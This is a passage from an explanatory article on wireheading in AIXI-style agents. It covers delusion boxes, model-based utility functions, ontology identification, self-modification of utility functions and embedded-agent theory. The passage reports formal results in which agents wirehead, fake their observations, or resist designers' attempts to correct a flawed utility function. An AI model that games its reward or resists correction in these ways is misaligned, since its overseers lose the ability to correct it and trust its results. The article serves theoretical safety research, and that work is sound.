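Everitt and Hutter (2016) later proposed a way to avoid such a list. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to wirehead. The constraint refers to the agent's own beliefs, so nobody has to specify which actions count as wireheading.

The proof also requires zero to be the lowest possible utility. Suppose a failed quest counts as −1. The quest is then worth $0.3-0.7=-0.4$, while the game is still worth 0.1 because the fake rescues count as 0, so the agent prefers the game. Scoring fake rescues at −1 as well lowers the game's value to $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, and the agent prefers the quest again. If utility has no lower bound, no fixed penalty for fake rescues is sure to be low enough.

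Heinisch says that nothing is lost by treating the box as a single final action. The algebra does extend to longer plans, because if every history in which the agent has built a box gets a utility of 0, those histories add nothing to the value of any plan. But boxes become much harder to identify, since building one may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. And because $d$ can be any function, the definition of a box also covers spectacles and noise filters, which improve the agent's view. Assigning a utility of 0 to every box would rule those out too, and it would make a real rescue worthless if the agent built a box afterwards.

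### "Still the same problem"

Mennen had written that with utility defined on programs there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". Heinisch replied that this holds only if the designers can specify which environments contain delusion boxes and the like. When Mennen asked what this meant, Heinisch explained that somebody still has to say which combinations of actions and environments involve a box, and called this "still the same problem, just phrased differently."

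Mennen thought AIXI could solve this fairly easily. Some program $q_1$ will give the agent the same observations as another program $q_2$ while doing something else in the background, and AIXI considers both possibilities.

That answers a question about beliefs, but Heinisch was asking about preferences. AIXI doesn't need to be told whether it is looking at a princess or a picture of one, because its mixture gives weight to worlds of both kinds. For $U$ to give $q_1$ and $q_2$ different values, though, somebody has to define it so that it identifies which program contains the princess, and considering both programs doesn't help with that.

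Still, Mennen's function requires designers to recognise a rescue, whereas Heinisch's proof requires them to recognise every way of faking one. A function that could find the princess in any program would give a low score to fake rescues, including kinds that nobody had thought of, without containing any description of a delusion box.

### Finding a diamond in a program

Heinisch's earlier post had left open the hard question of how to recognise what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, calls a central part of this question the ontology identification problem. An ontology here is the set of basic things that a model of the world is made of. To keep complicated human values out of the problem, Yudkowsky asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms.

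If AIXI has a camera, the output of each of its programs is easy to interpret because it has to match the camera's signal. What happens inside the program has no such clear interpretation. One program might track individual atoms, while another might simulate a civilisation whose scientists predict the camera's signal. No known general rule can find the amount of diamond in both, and the agent would need such a rule even if it had unlimited computing power to run all these programs. Rewarding pictures of diamonds instead would recreate the problem with the princess, since the agent could get something to hold pictures in front of the camera.

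Designers could instead restrict the agent to models in a format they understand. In Yudkowsky's example, they know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics. Every hypothesis is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms, and the utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The real world doesn't fit any such universe directly, so the simplest hypothesis that matches the evidence is a universe of indivisible atoms containing a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. The agent tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer. It places no value on real diamonds because they are not made of indivisible atoms.

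A fixed format can exclude the true world, but the set of all programs includes every computable world in formats that nobody can read. A commenter under the February post added that if the world is at least as complex as the agent, even AIXI's mixture may not contain a program that matches it exactly. The remaining programs are approximations selected for predicting observations correctly, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally accurate about what the utility function measures.

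### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Mennen's post mentioned another solution, which Hibbard had developed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from what happens in the model. People do something similar. Hibbard values the happiness of pet dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen and judges it from beliefs about them. Watching a film changes a person's beliefs about a make-believe world but not about the real one. An agent that made the same distinction would not mistake rescuing the princess in *Super Mario* for rescuing a real one.

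Hibbard doesn't try to read arbitrary programs. Designers who know nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based utility function at all, but designers of machines for the physical world know roughly what it contains. They can supply specifications, such as a person's name, description and photographs, which an algorithm matches to structures in the model once the agent has learned it. The model $q_0$ is the single most probable program that involves chance, written in a practical format such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which describes how a set of variables influence each other over time. The utility of a history is then

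$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z),$$

where $z$ ranges over the possible histories of the model's internal states. As in Mennen's design, utility depends on events behind the observations.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, a switch takes a random position every fourth step and otherwise stays where it is. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. It can see the switch unless it turns on a delusion box, which replaces its observations with whatever the agent chooses. If utility compared predictions with observations, the agent could use the box to display its own predictions and score 1 every time. Hibbard's function instead compares predictions with the switch's position in the learned model. An agent that keeps watching the switch gets three predictions in four right and guesses the fourth, for an average of $(3+0.5)/4=0.875$, while an agent that leaves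 the box on can only guess and averages 0.5.

The agent therefore has a reason to keep its view clear, but only when it needs information. In this example, one look after each random change is enough, so the box could stay on for the other three steps without loss. Hibbard noted in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) that the argument does not apply to deterministic environments, because an agent with an accurate model can then predict everything without looking. Such an agent neither gains nor loses from the delusion. Hibbard also explains that the result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, because their self-deluding agents have utility functions based only on observations. A model-based function also uses actions, which lets the agent account for what the box would hide.

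Both of Hibbard's examples assume that the specification picks out the right part of the learned model. In one, utility depends on "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only if the model has exactly one such variable. Hibbard acknowledges that matching the specification to the model can fail and that two examples prove nothing about agents in general.

Relying only on the most probable model can also mislead an agent, a problem Mennen's design avoids. Suppose the game is a real rescue in one world of weight 0.1 and fake in ten worlds of weight 0.09 each. The world with the real rescue is the most probable, so an agent that relies on that model alone values the game at 1 and plays it, even though its own evidence makes a real rescue unlikely. Mennen's agent considers all eleven worlds and values the game at 0.1.

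Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defended the approach two months after Heinisch's post. For an agent with a reward signal, the delusion box corresponds exactly to the rat's wire, so Hibbard considers it the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents without such a signal. If that is right, model-based utility is a way to avoid wireheading. Hibbard also reports avoiding methamphetamine addiction for the same kind of reason, since a model of the world predicts that it would destroy things Hibbard cares about now, such as health and family. But that example is about protecting one's present motives, which the delusion box leaves alone because it changes only what the agent sees.

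Hibbard responds to the objection that the agent needs an accurate model by saying that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways. For example, somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may get shot while drying their hair. That kind of mistake leads to a bad prediction, which the agent can learn from. However, if the specification for "princess" matches a character on a screen, the model can predict every observation correctly and the agent will still save the wrong princess. Later in 2013, Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability.

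## When the agent is part of the world it models

In the February post, Heinisch calls dualism the "most worrisome conceptual feature" of AIXI. The agent and its environment run on separate Turing machines. The agent can influence its environment only by sending actions, and nothing in the environment can reach the machine that chooses them. Heinisch takes the term from the philosophy of mind, where René Descartes held that minds are separate from the physical world. The assumption is wrong for any version of AIXI that somebody builds, because it will be a physical object that a falling rock can smash or a programmer can edit.

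### Damage that AIXI does not plan for

AIXI's formula is dualistic because it takes a maximum over actions in every future cycle, which assumes the agent will choose the action with the highest expected value whatever has happened to its computer by then. Suppose two cycles remain, and in the last one the best action is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. There is an even chance that a cosmic ray will first flip a bit in the agent's memory and make it send the worst action. Using a shield against the ray reduces the total value by 0.1. With the shield the agent would get 0.9, and without it 0.5 on average. But in any program that responds to its actions as usual, AIXI values going without the shield at 1, so it doesn't use the shield, because the formula assumes the best last action either way.

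AIXI can represent some kinds of damage. A program in its mixture can model a cut motor cable by ignoring the agent's actions after some event, or a broken camera by returning blank observations. But no program can represent an event as changing which action the agent chooses, because every program receives the action as an input.

This limits what the post can prove about wireheading. Heinisch notes that the delusion box is one of the few examples of wireheading compatible with dualism. The box leaves the functions $U_\nu$ as the designers wrote them. A physical machine stores those functions in memory, and if something overwrites them, the delusion-box lemma no longer describes what the machine will maximise. Ring and Orseau also treat the two problems separately, first letting agents control their inputs and then considering environments that can read and write the agent's program, so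 the agent can die.

### When the utility function can change

In the November post, Heinisch had already considered a utility function that changes through an accident, a programmer's correction of a mistake, or the agent's own wireheading. The post compares three agents. The first, which we can call the present-function agent, judges the whole future by its current function and plans as if it would keep that function. A running-total agent scores each cycle by the function it will have in that cycle. A final-function agent scores everything by the function it will have at the end.

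Heinisch tests them on the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment from an earlier paper by Orseau and Ring. The agent is offered maximal utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton that takes the same default action forever. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent would accept. In Heinisch's version, whether the agent accepts depends on which utility function counts.

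Suppose each cycle scores between 0 and 1, and a cycle of ordinary work scores 0.6. Accepting the new function uses up the current cycle, which then scores 0 under the current function. The new function gives every cycle a score of 1, whatever happens in it. Let $u_t$ be the function in memory at cycle $t$, and let $n$ be the number of cycles after the current cycle $k$, so the last cycle is $m=k+n$.

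| Agent | Total it maximises | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-function | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_k(yx_{1:t})$ | $0.6n$ | $0.6+0.6n$ |
| Running-total | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_t(yx_{1:t})$ | $n$ | $0.6+0.6n$ |
| Final-function | $\sum_{t=k}^{m}u_m(yx_{1:t})$ | $1+n$ | $0.6+0.6n$ |

The final-function agent always accepts. The running-total agent gives up 0.6 now to gain 0.4 in each later cycle, so it accepts if at least two cycles follow. The present-function agent refuses, but for a poor reason. It expects to keep working as well as before, so the only effect it foresees is one lost cycle. If it lost nothing in the present cycle by accepting, it would be indifferent.

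Heinisch rejected the final-function agent because it wireheads whenever it can, and the present-function agent because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take. That left the running-total agent, and Heinisch asked readers for its flaws. A commenter replied that this agent will also wirehead if it can influence its future utility functions, since it will steer towards functions that are easy to satisfy. Heinisch agreed that it probably would, depending heavily on how many cycles were left.

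The same commenter asked whether the present-function agent could anticipate its own change. Suppose it makes two moves, sending A or B each time, and its present function values AA at 10, AB at −1, BA at 0 and BB at 1. Between moves, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. If the agent sends A first to get AA, its altered self will send B, and the original function values AB at only −1. It would do better to send B first, which would lead to BB, worth 1. Heinisch thought the agent would not foresee the change, because AIXI does not model itself as part of the environment.

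Another commenter proposed an agent that does foresee it. The agent predicts what its later versions will choose by their own functions, then scores the results by its present function, so its successive versions are in effect players in a game. If its present function gives a simpleton's cycles 0.1 each, accepting the gambit is worth $0.1n$ and refusing is worth $0.6+0.6n$, so it always refuses. Heinisch first thought this design was the same as the running-total agent, then worked out corrected equations for it and wrote that it was "not really AIXI anymore", but added "I like it".

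Later results support the commenters. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies three closely related agents. The "hedonistic" agent judges each step by its future utility function, much as the running-total agent does, and switching to a function that always returns 1 is provably optimal for it. Unlike Heinisch's agent, it judges even the cycle of the switch by the new function, so it loses no utility by switching. The "ignorant" agent resembles the present-function agent and is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. The "realistic" agent, like the commenter's design, anticipates how a modification will change its behaviour but judges the result by its current function. Any modification it makes provably leaves its later actions optimal by the original function.

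One example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its later self would then have no reason to win at chess. This also answers a commenter who had told Heinisch that any machine guided by an internal measure will change that measure if it can. The agent can change the measure, but it uses its present measure to decide whether to do so.

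The theorem assumes that only the agent's own actions can modify it and that the agent knows which ones do, so it doesn't cover modification by the cosmic ray. It also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chessboard program to make itself appear to win, which is the delusion-box problem again. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly written utility function.

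### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove dualism altogether, in two steps. They first place the agent's code and memory inside the environment. In each cycle the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides which program it actually gets. An outside machine with unlimited power still runs the code. In the second step, the environment runs it too, so the agent has only as much computing power as its world provides. The best agent is then

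$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program, of limited length, and $\pi_t$ is the program it has become by cycle $t$. The distribution $\rho$ describes how the world changes the program, $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of cycle $t$. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every cycle, but this one has a single maximum, over the initial program, followed by a sum over what the world might do.

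One example in the paper is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern that serves as its heart, and utility is 1 while the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and the agent may have to learn and react in sophisticated ways to protect it. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, and its boundary with the environment may blur or vanish.

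In a paragraph found in only one surviving copy of the February post, Heinisch credits this approach with avoiding dualism but objects that it describes no agent beyond the level of physical determinism. The equation supports that objection because it ranks starting patterns without specifying how a good one reasons. Orseau and Ring themselves write that only whoever writes the initial program exercises genuine choice. They see this as an advantage because the equation picks the program that does best, whether or not that program can reason about itself.

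Anyone who wants to build such an agent still has to find the program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, worked on one obstacle. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a study by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who consider the framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. But they show that a self-modifying agent can run into problems of self-reference if it treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their formal-logic model, one naive design lets the agent put off an important task forever.

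### Repairs from the comments

Some commenters on the February post tried to keep more of AIXI. One suggested that the agent could predict its own hardware. It would imagine controlling its output directly for the next step only, then use a physical model of its computer to predict what it would do afterwards. Such an agent wouldn't drop a rock on its own computer, because the model predicts that a smashed computer sends no output. But the model contains a computer running the same model, so the simulation always needs more computing power than the agent has. The commenter proposed shortcuts, such as a rule that the output stops after a rock hits the computer. This could work for dangers that the designers or the agent already understand, but the designers have to supply each rule or the agent has to learn it.

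Another commenter proposed starting with a specific computer architecture and treating its rules as probably but not certainly true. The agent is an initial state of that computer. Its hypotheses cover all sequences of states, and the proposal multiplies the probability of any transition the architecture forbids by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. With $p=0$, the agent is certain that nothing can interfere with its computer, which is dualism again. With $p=1$, its designers would have to write a program without knowing how the computer works.

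Suppose $p=0.001$, and before this adjustment the agent's evidence gives even odds that a cosmic ray will flip a certain bit in the next step. The adjustment makes the odds 1,000 to 1 against. If many earlier flips have raised the unadjusted probability to 99.999 percent, the adjusted odds are about 100 to 1 in favour. So the agent starts out trusting its hardware but can learn that something is interfering with it. It could even use what it learns to reprogram itself in ways the architecture was supposed to rule out. The commenter compared this to a person who studies physics and then operates on their own brain.

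This proposal partly answers Heinisch's objection to Orseau and Ring, because knowing the architecture gives designers something to program. But it still defines the best agent as the initial state with the highest expected utility, without giving a method for finding that state.

### Worlds that fit no hypothesis

The most damaging objection in the comments is that the agent's hypotheses can only approximate a world at least as complex as the agent. Any world that contains the agent is at least that complex. AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so none of them can fully describe a world with AIXI in it. A finite version that runs every program of up to 20 bits for a fixed number of steps per cycle has the same problem. It runs about two million programs, so its world does about two million times as much computing per cycle as any one of its hypotheses can.

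The commenter granted that the mixture would still predict observations better than any computable method. But a hypothesis that predicts well can be wrong about utility.

For example, suppose one approximation gives each actual observation a probability of 0.99 but is wrong about whether the princess is safe. Another gives each observation 0.98 and is right about the princess. After 1,000 observations, the weight of the first relative to the second has grown by a factor of about 26,000, so the added evidence has made the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

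The objection would fail if similar environments always had similar utilities, but then the designers would need a measure of similarity that matches what they care about. The objection is strongest against the form of utility that Heinisch prefers. A standard utility function scores the history that the agent observes, so it doesn't need a true description of the world behind that history, but this also makes it vulnerable to fake princesses.

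### Formal theories of embedded agents

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and observations as one sequence from one program and applies the universal mixture to the whole sequence. Its own actions then become evidence about which program is running. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, program $\nu_i$ has the weight

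$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)},$$

so programs that expected the agent to take that action gain weight. In ordinary AIXI, actions alone never change the weights.

This can prevent the agent from learning even a trivial environment, such as one that repeats each action back as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that the joint mixture gives to the correct rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI includes this environment among its hypotheses, so the corresponding probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

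The problem arises because a semimeasure's probabilities can add up to less than one. The joint mixture keeps reserving the missing probability for the sequence ending, even though it doesn't end. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to one lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does, as long as the interaction continues forever. It is an open question whether this extends to environments that involve chance.

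The negative result concerns the worst possible sequence of actions, which no algorithm could produce. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so they have not proved that the agent behaves badly. They also share Heinisch's doubt about Orseau and Ring's framework. They write that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

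Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed in 2015. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the oracle themselves. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. They say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself, since it still has unlimited computing power.

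Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, build on that work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). In their theory, each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. This is circular, because the agent's beliefs determine its actions and it also has beliefs about those actions. They prove that a consistent solution exists, using an oracle that gives random answers where a definite one would lead to a paradox. The true universe can then be among the agent's hypotheses, in which case the agent's predictions converge to the truth.

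*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 overview, credits this framework with overcoming AIXI's inability to consider itself or other AIXI agents part of its environment. The framework does answer the first half of the commenter's objection, since a world containing the agent can now match a hypothesis. But the guarantee covers only predictions of actions and observations, and two universes can agree on all of those while differing in whether a hidden princess is safe. The agents also maximise a reward that arrives with their observations, the arrangement Heinisch set out to replace.

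The framework doesn't settle Heinisch's worry about tampering either. Meulemans and colleagues say their requirements leave out the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy. They list as an open problem how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision algorithm or goals while staying true to its earlier goals. They also expect any practical approximation of their uncomputable agents to lose the guarantee that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses.
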